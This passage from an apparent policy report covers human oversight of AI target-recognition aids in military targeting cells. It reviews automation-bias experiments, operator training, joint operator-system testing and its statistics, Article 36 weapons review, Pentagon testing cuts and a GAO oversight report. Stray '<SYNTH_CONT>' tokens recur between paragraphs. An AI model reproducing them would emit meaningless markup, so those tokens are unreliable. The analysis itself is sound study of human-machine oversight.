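Accepting half the candidates unexamined gains about one launcher and adds 22 wrong confirmations. Rejecting half unexamined loses 8 launchers, but the share of confirmations that are right stays at 77%, so an overseer who looks only at the last column would not notice. The operator in the last row works as hard as the one in the first but wrongly confirms as many vehicles as the operator who accepts half the candidates unexamined, so the value of the check depends on the other evidence as much as on the effort.

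These acceptance rates are invented, but several experiments have tried to measure how often people follow a machine when it is wrong and ignore it when it is right.

### West Point cadets and the aircraft task

Kahn and colleagues made the most direct comparison of military and civilian participants. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. To match the two groups, they included only members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

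Participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft and learned after each one whether they were right. They then identified ten more, with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. After most answers, they received a recommendation, which the survey described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The survey also described this adviser as either having completed extensive testing and training or still going through it. The researchers randomized whether each recommendation was right.

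The main results cover the five easier rounds, in which participants could compare all three features with a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, a statistically significant difference. Cadets reportedly rejected correct advice at a rate of 44.4%, and the public at 45.1%. Taken at face value, these rates show that cadets had less than half the public's automation bias and about as much algorithm aversion.

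Both pairs of figures need care because the trial totals don't seem to fit the paper's description. It describes the trials as those in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals, 516 for cadets and 1,592 for the public, are close to the number of all easier trials with AI advice. Four of the nine equally likely conditions involved an AI, so 702 people answering five rounds each would produce about 1,560 such trials. The advice was right in roughly half of them, so nobody could have followed wrong advice in those.

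This explains why the paper's statistical model gives rates about twice as high, at 8.3% for cadets (uncertainty range 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). The model uses only the trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. These rates are more useful to a designer, who needs to know how often people follow wrong advice.

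A more serious problem with the rejection rates is that the researchers counted participants as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. If someone first answered "friendly", received the correct advice "friendly" and kept that answer, the coding seems to count this as rejecting correct advice. If the advice was right in half of the public's 1,592 trials, the 718 recorded rejections would mean that people turned down correct advice nine times in ten. It is much more likely that many of them already agreed with it.

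The experiment therefore doesn't show how common algorithm aversion was, or whether cadets were as prone to it as the public. Researchers could find out from the same data by counting only the trials in which correct advice contradicted the participant's first answer. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

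### Whether training explains the cadets' results

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets less likely to follow wrong advice, though they say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and the cadets scored about twice as high as the public on AI knowledge. They were also more sceptical of AI's accuracy. People who thought AI was generally more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points among the public, but were outnumbered by 7 points among cadets.

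But the cadets were already better at the task. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have more reason to take advice than people who can see the answer. The gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill.

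The groups differed in other ways too. The surveys were three years apart, and chatbots that sometimes give confident wrong answers became familiar in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying the aircraft takes no knowledge of technology and that most people's understanding of AI changed little, but a public sample from 2025 might still have been warier. The cadets had also won places at a selective academy and received a little course credit for taking part. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public sample.

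There is no sign that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. In the model that controlled for West Point attendance, neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted whether someone followed wrong advice. The cadets' training may have made the difference, but so could selection or motivation. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning some cadets to a course on working with AI and testing them alongside cadets who had not yet taken it.

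Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to matched members of the public. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of well-judged confidence. However, the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the cadets were responding to a reassuring description of an adviser that was right no more often than the other one. In a targeting cell, relying on such a description would be sensible only if the system had been tested in the conditions the operator was facing.

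### Knowing a little about AI

The public sample came from a larger survey of about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Sweden, China and Japan. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used the survey to study how experience of AI affects people's use of its advice. When participants received advice, whether from a human or an AI, they changed their answer 23% of the time.

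Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's AI background by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. When measured by experience alone, the chance similarly rose from 20% to 25%, then fell to 18%. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

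Changing an answer could correct a mistake or introduce one, because the advice was right about half the time. The appendix compares these two kinds of change among people who had done badly during practice. Corrections made up around 50% of these changes for people with little AI background and nearly 70% for those with the most. Few participants were at the top of the AI background scale, though, with only 25 of the 9,016 answering both knowledge questions completely correctly.

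The survey compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show that teaching someone about AI would move them along the curve. If teaching did move people along it, a short introductory course might make some beginners follow the machine more often. A military that plans to prepare operators with a one-hour briefing on AI should check that the briefing doesn't do this.

Skill at the task mattered about as much as AI background. Participants who identified none of the practice aircraft correctly changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who identified all five. This is a reason for a targeting cell to teach operators to recognise launchers and farm trucks unaided before teaching them how the software works.

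### When the evidence has gone

People deferred to a machine far more often in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The machine was a robot that gave random advice.

In the first experiment, 135 students played drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial images for about two thirds of a second each, marked with a tick for enemies or a wavy line for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to remember which one it had. A humanlike robot, either in the room or projected onto a screen, agreed or disagreed with the answer. The student then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Before the task, the researchers showed students pictures of a drone strike's effects and of civilians, including children, so that they would take it seriously.

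Students reversed 58.3% of their identifications when the robot disagreed and kept 98.8% when it agreed. They initially identified 72.1% of the targets correctly, but only 53.8% of their final answers were right in the rounds where the robot disagreed.

The second experiment repeated the task online with 423 people. They reversed 67.3% of their identifications when a virtual robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, worse than chance. The robot's appearance and manner made little difference. People reversed 65.1% of these identifications for a plain machine that displayed its answer as text, and 67.9% for a humanlike robot that spoke and gestured.

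Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military target identification. Participants had to remember a symbol rather than recognise an object. They never learned whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to discover that the robot's answers were guesses. The robot told them that it could make mistakes, but the more interactive versions also argued for their answers when a participant did not change their own.

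Some of this deference was reasonable given what the participants knew. In the first experiment, students who reversed their answer had an average initial confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. Someone who half remembers a symbol, and believes that the robot saw it too, may reasonably accept the robot's answer. The experiments show that people readily defer to an unproven machine when they are uncertain, but not how often that deference was unreasonable. Participants were less likely to reverse an answer of "civilians" than one of "enemies", so they resisted the robot somewhat more when following it would lead to an attack.

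The 58.3% is not directly comparable with the cadets' 3.9%, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases in which the machine disagreed with the person, while the cadet figure covers all AI advice in the easier rounds. Even the adjusted 8.3% seems to include some wrong advice that matched a cadet's own wrong answer.

Part of the gap is probably real, because the two tasks gave people different chances to check. In the easier aircraft rounds, the picture showed the features needed to answer the question, and participants had a guide to compare them with. They could therefore check the aircraft themselves, although Kahn and colleagues do not state whether it stayed on screen while people gave their final answer. In the robot experiments, the symbol had disappeared before the robot gave its answer, and the image that came back contained no evidence about who was there, so participants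 could only compare the robot's answer with their memory.

Neither study tested this explanation by changing only the evidence. Horowitz and Kahn's survey comes closest, since its harder rounds hid one of the aircraft's three features completely. People changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in those rounds. That fits the explanation, but the effect is small, perhaps because the other two features were still visible. The talking robot and the different participants may also explain some of the gap.

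An operator who can reopen the image and zoom in on the bales is in much the same position as the cadets. If the drone has flown on and the system has kept only the label, the operator's position is closer to that of the students with the robot. Training cannot make up for missing evidence, so the first step is to keep the image available until the operator has answered.

### Aids that raise false alarms and aids that miss

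Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, taking no precautions while it is silent. Frequent false alarms reduce compliance and frequent misses reduce reliance, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (2007). A commander who lowers a recogniser's threshold gets more candidates but also more false alarms, and after a week of these, operators may start dismissing real launchers too.

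Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, tested both false alarms and misses for the US Army Research Laboratory. They had 24 students act as the gunner in a simulated tank while also supervising a ground robot and answering spoken questions. An aid showed the direction of hostile soldiers with an icon on the screen and a vibrating belt. It was right in 60% of cases for every student. For half the students, it signalled all 10 hostile targets but raised 8 false alarms. For the other half, it raised no false alarms but missed 8 of the 10 targets.

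Which aid worked better depended on how well students thought they could control their attention. Those who rated their control as good found more targets with the aid that missed most of them, apparently because they kept searching when it gave no alert. They seem to have ignored many alerts, including correct ones, from the aid that signalled every target. Students who rated their control as poor did better with that aid, because they followed its alerts. When the aid missed most targets, they took the lack of an alert to mean there was no target and overlooked the targets too.

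These results are uncertain because each aid was used by 12 students, who were split again by attention control. They still give evaluators a reason to look at individual operators, since a team's average could look acceptable even if half the operators followed every alert and the other half ignored them.

Each route in the experiment also included 10 civilians, whom the aid never signalled. Students were supposed to report them but noticed only 32% to 58% on average, depending on the aid and the robot task. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, a fully reliable aid helped students find more hostile targets, but they noticed fewer civilians. An accurate recogniser can therefore make an operator less aware of the people whose presence should stop an attack. Training should score operators on what they notice around a candidate target, as well as on whether they identify it correctly.

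Chen and Terrence cite a review which found that aids less than about 70% reliable were worse than no aid. This threshold is not comparable with the share of flags that are right, because reliability in Chen and Terrence's own experiment also counted the times when the aid was correctly silent. By that measure, the recogniser on the road is 95% reliable, even though only 27% of its flags are right.

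### Why rare errors are harder to catch

A more accurate recogniser produces fewer wrong labels, but it can make people worse at catching the ones that remain. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) studied this process experimentally in *The Development of Overtrust*. They asked 110 people to imagine a four-week safari during which a robot fed their cat at home. Each day, participants could either enjoy the safari or make a dull drive to a village to check that the robot had worked. The robot fed the cat faultlessly until the fourth week, and as the successes mounted, participants trusted it more and checked less. It then failed on three consecutive days, and the cat died if its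 owner had not checked. Participants' own experience influenced them much more than a demonstration of the robot's skills or other people's reports, which had little or only temporary effect.

The study used an imaginary cat and civilian participants who watched videos, so its conditions were very different from those in a targeting cell. But operators face the same incentive to skip checks, because each check takes effort and nearly always confirms that the machine was right.

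In the earlier convoy example, 25 of the recogniser's 475 flags were wrong. If operators catch nine in ten of the wrong flags, they wrongly confirm two or three vehicles. If a long run of correct labels makes them careless and they catch only half, they wrongly confirm 12 or 13. That is more than twice the 5 that a careful operator wrongly confirmed in the road example, where most of the flags were wrong.

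### Practice with the machine's known errors

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines case studies of Tesla's Autopilot, airliners, and Army and Navy air defence, and recommends reducing automation bias through training, design and processes. Training can also make the bias worse. The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to react quickly and trust the system, so an evaluator needs to know what a course teaches before counting it as a safeguard.

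The most promising exercise is practice on candidates whose identity the instructor already knows, including some that the recogniser mislabelled. A trainee might confirm a truck as a launcher, then see a photograph of the same truck unloading hay. The safari experiment suggests this may work better than a lecture, because people learned from what happened to them and largely disregarded what they were told, but this is an inference from a civilian study. None of the experiments described above, including the one by Kahn and colleagues, compared operators who had practised on known errors with operators who had not.

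The mistakes in the exercise should come from the recogniser that the trainees will use. An operator who is only warned that AI can be wrong does not learn to look for bales on a truck's bed. The exercise also needs correct labels that look wrong at first sight, or trainees may just learn to reject more. In the first table, rejecting half the candidates unexamined reduced the wrong confirmations from 5 to 2, but it also lost 8 launchers. An instructor who looked only at the wrong confirmations could easily mistake the operator's greater reluctance to confirm for better judgment.

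Instructors also have to decide how often the machine should be wrong in training. If half the labels are wrong, trainees will stay alert, but they may relax when they reach a unit where 19 labels in 20 are right. Some sessions should therefore be long and dull, with perhaps 5 wrong labels among 200, to show whether trainees keep checking after an hour without finding an error.

### Feedback

Practice on known errors gives trainees feedback on whether they were right. The experiments give only indirect evidence of how much this feedback contributes. Everyone in the aircraft surveys received feedback during practice, so the surveys had no comparison group without it. Participants in the robot experiments received no feedback and followed random advice through 12 rounds, but Holbrook and colleagues did not test whether feedback would have stopped them.

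Experience in the field is a poor substitute for feedback in training, because operators seldom learn what a vehicle really was, and the few cases they can check can easily mislead them about how reliable an aid is. Suppose 90% of one aid's alerts are right and 70% of another's. Once an operator has checked ten alerts from each, there is about a one in four chance that the better aid has raised at least two false alarms, and about a one in seven chance that the worse aid has raised no more than one.

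Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, gave 22 drone operators in the US Army's simulator a target identification aid that was either 90% or 70% accurate. The operators had to verify each alert from the aid. They designed the experiment to produce a difference in trust, but operators with the 90% aid did not trust it clearly more than the others trusted the 70% aid.

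The most fatigued operators seemed to trust the accurate aid more, and the inaccurate one less, than their less tired colleagues did. The experiment had so few participants that this may not hold up in a larger study. If it does, operators at the end of a long shift may check an accurate aid less and dismiss an inaccurate one too quickly. The experiment examined trust and use of the aid, so it does not show whether feedback helps operators catch more errors.

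### Accuracy figures for the conditions at hand

*The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System* (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2007) describes a small experiment on telling operators how accurate the recogniser is. The participants were 12 expert radar image analysts serving in the Israeli Air Force. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, some of them targets, and red boxes marked the objects that a simulated recogniser had picked out. The researchers told the analysts whether 80%, 50% or 33% of the boxes marked real targets. The analysts also worked through similar images with no boxes.

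| Share of boxes that were right | Targets the analysts marked, without and with boxes | Non-targets they marked, without and with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58%, rising to 71% | 18%, rising to 27% |
| 50% | 69% in both cases | 24% and 23% |
| 33% | 66%, falling to 52% | 26%, falling to 21% |

The analysts marked more objects with the 80% recogniser and fewer with the 33% recogniser, whether or not they were targets. Setter and colleagues found that reliability changed only how willing the analysts were to call something a target, not their ability to tell targets from other objects.

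The analysts always knew the true accuracy of the boxes, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of knowing that figure from the effect of the boxes themselves. It does suggest that serving analysts adjust to a recogniser's accuracy in a sensible direction.

Giving operators an accuracy figure for local conditions could make them more cautious on the road, where about one flag in four is right, and less cautious in the convoy, where the figure is 95%. On the road, they should confirm fewer wrong flags but would also miss more launchers. In the convoy, they could accept more of the 25 wrong flags. Operators can use the figure to judge how much to doubt a flag at first, but they still need other evidence to decide about a particular truck.

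Setter and colleagues argue that separate confidence levels for each object could work better than one figure for the whole recogniser. Analysts would then relax their standard only for the objects most likely to be targets. This would help if the confidence levels were accurate in the conditions of use. If the recogniser gave a hay truck high confidence, the relaxed standard would make analysts more likely to confirm it as a target.

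### Refresher training

Operators may forget their training or grow careless after months of correct labels. The brief effect of demonstrations in the safari experiment suggests that one course at the start of a posting will not be enough. None of the experiments above followed operators for months after a course, so they give no basis for repeating it every three months rather than every twelve. A military could find a suitable interval by repeating the same kind of practice session and seeing when operators begin to catch fewer errors.

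Operators need new training, even outside the regular schedule, when the recogniser's errors are likely to change. If engineers retrain it to handle hay trucks, it may start mislabelling fuel tankers, while operators who practised on the old version are still checking for hay bales. A move to another region can also change the errors. Operators should practise on the new version's known errors before they confirm any of its candidates, so the testers have to give the instructors their list of errors before the software reaches the unit.

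## Testing the operator and the system together

Testers have to test the operators, the recogniser and the screen together to find out how many of the recogniser's errors the operators will catch at work. This is true even if the testers already know what errors the recogniser makes and the operators have been trained to look for them.

### What separate scores leave open

Testing the recogniser and the operators separately does not show how often both will misidentify the same vehicle. Suppose the recogniser, tested alone, labels 50 of 1,000 civilian vehicles as missile launchers, and operators who judge the same vehicles without labels also make 50 mistakes. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will misidentify about 2 or 3 of the same vehicles, but the number could be anywhere from 0 to 50 depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Even this calculation assumes that operators judge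 a labelled vehicle as they would an unlabelled one, and a label often changes people's answers.

CNAS (2025) similarly warns that, for AI-enabled systems in general, technical measures of performance may not match performance in operations.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.89* (2020) calls for actual operators to work through end-to-end scenarios while a system is still in development. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes operational testing, which comes later, as measuring whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the system in its planned environment.

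A recogniser should be tested with serving operators rather than its engineers, who already know what it confuses. Candidate targets should arrive as fast as they would in the busiest hour. The screen and communications link should be the ones the unit will use, since a mock-up that instantly delivers a second image of a candidate would hide a four-minute delay on the real link. Commanders should also take part, so that the test can show whether a withdrawn candidate disappears from their screens in time.

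### Running the test

The test should use recorded or simulated scenes, with no connection to a live weapon. A false candidate inserted into a real operation could lead to an attack on a real vehicle.

1. **Set the pass marks.** Testers write down the acceptable error rates before they see any results, so that nobody can adjust the standard to fit them.
2. **Choose the scenarios.** Some should fall inside the operating conditions, such as dry roads in summer, and some outside them, such as snow. Outside them, the test is whether the system withholds its labels and whether operators notice when it fails to.
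3. **Insert known errors.** False candidates should be mistakes the recogniser really makes, because a rock labelled as a launcher would fool nobody. Known misses should include people beside a real launcher whom the recogniser failed to mark.
4. **Compare three arrangements.** Half the operators see a scene with labels and half without, and the halves swap for the next scene. Testers also score the recogniser's labels as if they were final answers.
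5. **Record everything.** The log should show each confirmation, rejection, request for information and failure to answer, with its time and the evidence the operator had opened.

Developers should not see the test images. A recogniser that has trained on the inserted hay trucks will label them correctly, which leaves fewer errors for the operators to catch. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, requires an independent set of test data that developers never see. The set must share no examples with the training data and must include new kinds of example.

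### The measures that matter

The table gives hypothetical results for 100 launchers and 400 civilian vehicles. The third row multiplies the separate rates, as someone without a joint test might do.

| | Launchers identified | Civilian vehicles called launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 90 | 20 |
| Operators alone | 80 | 24 |
| Together, as predicted | 72 | 1 |
| Together, as measured | 78 | 14 |

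A developer could truthfully report that operators with the recogniser mistook fewer civilian vehicles for launchers than operators without it. But they caught only 6 of the recogniser's 20 false candidates (30%). They also rejected 12 of the 90 launchers it had flagged (13%) and noticed none of the 10 launchers it had missed. Testers should report both the share of errors caught and the share of correct candidates rejected, because an operator can catch more errors by rejecting more candidates.

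The 30% figure also affects how confident the recogniser should be before it gives a label. In the earlier example, it needs only 90% confidence if operators catch nine errors in ten, but nearly 99% if they catch three in ten.

A comparison with the operators who saw no labels helps explain the 14 mistakes. If those operators mistook 10 of the same 20 vehicles for launchers, the images probably caused about 10 of the mistakes and the labels about 4, although with numbers this small, a difference of 4 could be chance. Better evidence might prevent the 10, while preventing the 4 would require a different screen or different training. Eckstein and Irvine argued in 2001 that tests must isolate the recogniser's effect from everything else that influences an analyst.

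Response times help interpret the mistakes. Operators who confirm false candidates as quickly as real ones probably noticed nothing unusual. Those who take much longer may have had doubts that the available evidence could not settle.

The system has to collect a provisional answer before each request for information to show whether the request changed the answer. Suppose operators ask for another look 30 times and then change their answer 9 times, correcting 7 mistakes and making 2 new ones, for a net gain of 5 correct answers. If requests rarely change an answer, the second look may be repeating the first one's mistakes, or operators may be asking only because asking is part of the procedure.

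Testers should count the overrides that take effect too late. In the earlier missile example, the operator had 26 seconds to see a child and divert the missile. If 17 of 20 test overrides take effect after 10 seconds and the other three after 40, three missiles would have hit, even though the average time of 14.5 seconds is well under the limit.

### How many false candidates are enough

If six of 20 errors are caught, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. A perfect score can mislead even more. If operators wrongly confirm a share p of false candidates, their chance of making no mistakes on n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Operators with a true rate of 5% would get a perfect score on 60 false candidates about 4.6% of the time, so a perfect score suggests that the rate is below 5%. It does not show that the rate is below 1%, because operators with a true rate of 2% would get the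 same score about 30% of the time.

The next table gives the number of inserted false candidates needed for 95% confidence.

| To show a rate below | No wrong confirmations | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Testers have to fix the number of false candidates in advance. If they add more after every mistake until the results meet the standard, they give a poor system several chances to pass. A good system can also fail a test that allows no mistakes. Operators with a true error rate of 0.5%, half what a 1% standard allows, would get through 300 false candidates without a mistake only 22% of the time. A larger test that allows a few mistakes is fairer to them. Because error rates can differ by region and group, testers need a separate sample for each one they make a claim about.

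These numbers assume that every trial is independent, which is untrue when the same few people answer repeatedly. Suppose one operator in ten confirms every hay truck as a launcher and the others never do. A test with ten operators has a 35% chance of including none of the operators who make this mistake. Those ten would then judge all 300 hay trucks correctly, although operators across the force get 10% of them wrong.

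Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of trials per operator and ρ measures how similar one operator's answers are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.1, then 300 trials shared among ten operators are equivalent to about 77 independent ones, and a run with no mistakes shows only that the mistake rate is probably below about 4%. With 60 operators, the same 300 trials are equivalent to about 214 independent ones, and the limit falls to 1.4%. Testers need to estimate ρ from earlier tests, because a run with no mistakes cannot show how mistakes cluster.

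### Errors at a realistic rate

People check less after a long run of correct labels, so a test in which the system often makes errors will make operators look more careful than they are in service. This matters a great deal in the convoy, where about one flag in 19 is wrong, but little on the road, where about three in four are.

At the convoy's rate of false candidates, a test with 300 of them needs 5,700 candidates in all. With 12 minutes for each check and the breaks assumed earlier, 20 operators would need about a week. If half the candidates were false, the same team could finish in a day, but the operators would learn to expect an error half the time.

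Testers can run a short session with many errors to learn which mistakes fool operators, then a longer one with errors at a realistic rate to measure how many operators catch. If operators catch 95% of errors in the short session and 70% in the long one, planners should use the 70% figure. Even that may be too high, since people who know they are taking a test tend to be careful. Adding a few unannounced false candidates to routine exercises would help check this.

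### Guidance and the people to apply it

The U.S. Department of Defense manual calls for testing much of this, including workload, response time, how well users can predict the system's behaviour, and whether they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Every test strategy must include a plan for evaluating the person and machine as a team. But the manual does not apply to generative AI, so testers need another basis for assessing any language model that a targeting cell adds to its recogniser.

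The U.S. Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls tests of "calibrated trust" and human-machine teaming critical to avoiding costly rework. But the department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that its models and measures for human-machine teams are not yet comprehensive or mature.

Britain's main rules are in JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. It covers safety, quality and assurance throughout a system's life, according to AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. Cockburn and Farrow (2026) examine the practical difficulties of applying it in *AI Assurance in UK Defence*. The directive's second part, an ethical risk assessment toolkit, is not public, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *JSP 936*, so outsiders cannot fully judge how the ministry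 assesses risk. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* identifies a significant risk in developing models in test environments cut off from the real world.

Testing the operator and the system together takes people and time, and the Pentagon has reduced both. A May 2025 order cut the staff of the office that issued the operational testing manual by more than half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader*. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the cut was justified because a review had found redundant and non-essential work. Evaluators should check that the 2024 manual is still in force.

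The revision of Directive 3000.09 could add to the pressure. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version compressed testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgment.

### The legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review new weapons. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the treaty. The United States is not, but it reviews weapons under its own policy.

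A reviewer who approves a system because a person will tell civilians from fighters assumes that the person can do so with this recogniser and at this pace. The joint test checks that assumption. If operators catch most errors on summer roads but few in snow, the reviewer can approve the system for summer roads only. Approval does not make any particular attack lawful, so commanders still have to judge each one.

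Article 36 does not define "means or method of warfare", so whether it covers decision support systems can be disputed. One argument against is that software which only informs people is no more a weapon than a map is. Whatever the article strictly requires, there is good reason to review a recogniser used in a targeting cell, because the same recogniser, with the same errors, would face a review if engineers mounted it on an armed drone, and it may influence far more attacks from the cell.

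The treaty does not require states to publish their reviews. The Pentagon has also revealed little about which weapons have gone through the separate approval process under Directive 3000.09, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

### What to test again after a change

The results of a joint test apply only to the version of the recogniser, the screen and the pace that were tested. The table shows what a change to each of these can invalidate.

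| Change | What may no longer be true | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained recogniser | The list of known errors and the confidence scores | The recogniser's own tests, then the joint test with its new errors |
| New sensor, data feed or region | The operating conditions and the base rate | Both tests in the new conditions |
| New layout, label wording or default | The share of errors operators catch | The joint test, even if the recogniser is the same |
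| Lower threshold or fewer operators | The time available for each candidate | The joint test at the new pace |
| New communications link | The time an override takes | The override trials |

An update that makes the recogniser more accurate can still lead to more wrong confirmations. Suppose the old version raised 49 false alarms, all on hay trucks, and trained operators caught nine in ten, wrongly confirming about 5. The new version raises only 30, with 20 on hay trucks and 10 on fuel tankers. If the operators have never practised on tankers and catch only one in ten, they will wrongly confirm 2 hay trucks and 9 tankers, or 11 in all.

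Some changes are easy to overlook. According to the U.S. Department of Defense manual, training on the same data can produce a different model each time, so a developer who retrains a recogniser must test it again even if the data are unchanged. Testers must also consider the effects of compressing a model to run on different hardware. If a change alters what the weapon does or how people control it, lawyers also need to review the weapon again.

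Full joint tests take too long to repeat every time a team retrains the system overnight, as US teams did for Ukraine. Testers can run the new version on withheld images within hours and compare its errors with the old version's one by one. If a new kind of error appears, the unit can keep the old version, or turn off labels in the affected conditions, until operators have practised and taken the test. Under the manual, testers should support a means of returning to earlier versions or safer modes.

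A system's surroundings can change even if its software doesn't, for instance when farmers start using a new kind of trailer. The manual therefore requires a monitoring plan that identifies changes in the system or its surroundings that may call for more testing.

### The October 2026 accountability report

Some Pentagon officials do not know whether that monitoring will happen. On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published *Artificial Intelligence*, its survey of ten AI projects. GAO asked about a 2021 memo's six "responsible AI" tenets, which stress oversight, verification and monitoring. The review's director, Alissa Czyz, pointed out that the memo is not a department instruction, KJZZ reported.

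*GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that four of the ten officials said none of their project's requirements aligned with the tenets. Seven said monitoring would continue after fielding, and three did not know. Six said their offices had identified risks in operational use. Four said theirs had not, which could mean that those four projects were safe or that nobody had looked hard enough.

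Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the report, describes a complaint in an Air Force response that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Without that information, testers may be unable to tell whether a developer has already trained a model on their test images.

The division that teaches the tenets had filled only three of its 10 posts. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. The council through which the armed services share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four components said collaboration could have eased problems they had during that period.

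GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both by email but had implemented neither by 22 October. Its officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganisation, so the division may not get more staff soon.

The ten projects cannot represent the 378 that the department had counted by February, a total its officials thought was too low. The survey took place in the summer of 2025. An official who does not know about monitoring may still work on a system that someone else has arranged to monitor. GAO asked officials about governance and did not run the systems, so its findings do not include how often operators confirm wrong targets.

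## Recording decisions and investigating errors in use

A unit can find out how often its operators confirm wrong targets only if the system records each decision and someone checks a sample against other evidence. Investigators need the same records after a wrongful attack, because otherwise they have to rely on what tired people remember about one candidate target among hundreds.

### What to record for each candidate

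| Record | What it helps an investigator find out |
|---|---|
| The recogniser's version, threshold and settings | Whether anyone had tested this version, and whether a lowered threshold let the candidate through |
| Every image and database entry behind the candidate, with dates | Whether the information was out of date |
| The label, its score and the next most likely label | Whether the software gave any sign of doubt |
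| The screen as the operator saw it, with any warnings | Whether the operator could have noticed the error |
| What the operator opened, and for how long | Whether the operator looked at anything besides the label |
| The first and final answers, with times | Whether the label changed the operator's mind |
| Each request for more information, and its result | Whether anyone answered the operator's doubt |
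| The number of candidates waiting | How much pressure the operator was under |
| Who authorised the attack, on what evidence, and who objected | Who decided, and what they knew |

Each piece of information needs three dates: when a sensor or person observed the object, when someone entered the observation, and when someone last compared it with new evidence. If an analyst reopens a 2013 entry in 2024 and changes nothing, the database may date it 2024, although the observation is 11 years old. The operator's screen should show the date of the observation.

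Suppose the record for the hay truck shows that the image was two minutes old and that the operator viewed a close crop of it for nine seconds while 41 other candidates waited. The investigator can rule out old data and look at the workload and the crop. If the operator had instead spent four minutes on the truck and requested another angle that never came, the remedy would be more cameras or a rule against confirming a target while a request is open.

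Viewing time is only an upper limit on how long an operator paid attention to an image, since the image may stay open while the operator talks to someone. The system should also keep rejected candidates and a sample of images in which the recogniser flagged nothing, because investigators cannot find missed targets without them.

The software should write the log automatically, because a busy operator will fill in a form later from memory. Members of the unit should be able to add corrections but not alter existing entries.

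Poor records also prevent a military from defending its own conduct. In 2021 the Pentagon's inspector general found that US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, had followed doctrine and its own procedures before strikes. But Centcom's civilian-casualty paperwork was incomplete, so it could not prove that its subordinate commands had followed policy (recounted in DoD Office of Inspector General, 2026).

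### Reading a low rejection rate

Overseers often look first at what share of candidates operators reject. A rate near zero may mean that the recogniser is excellent or that operators are not checking its output. In each row of the next table, operators reject 10 of 1,000 candidates, including a few real targets in some rows.

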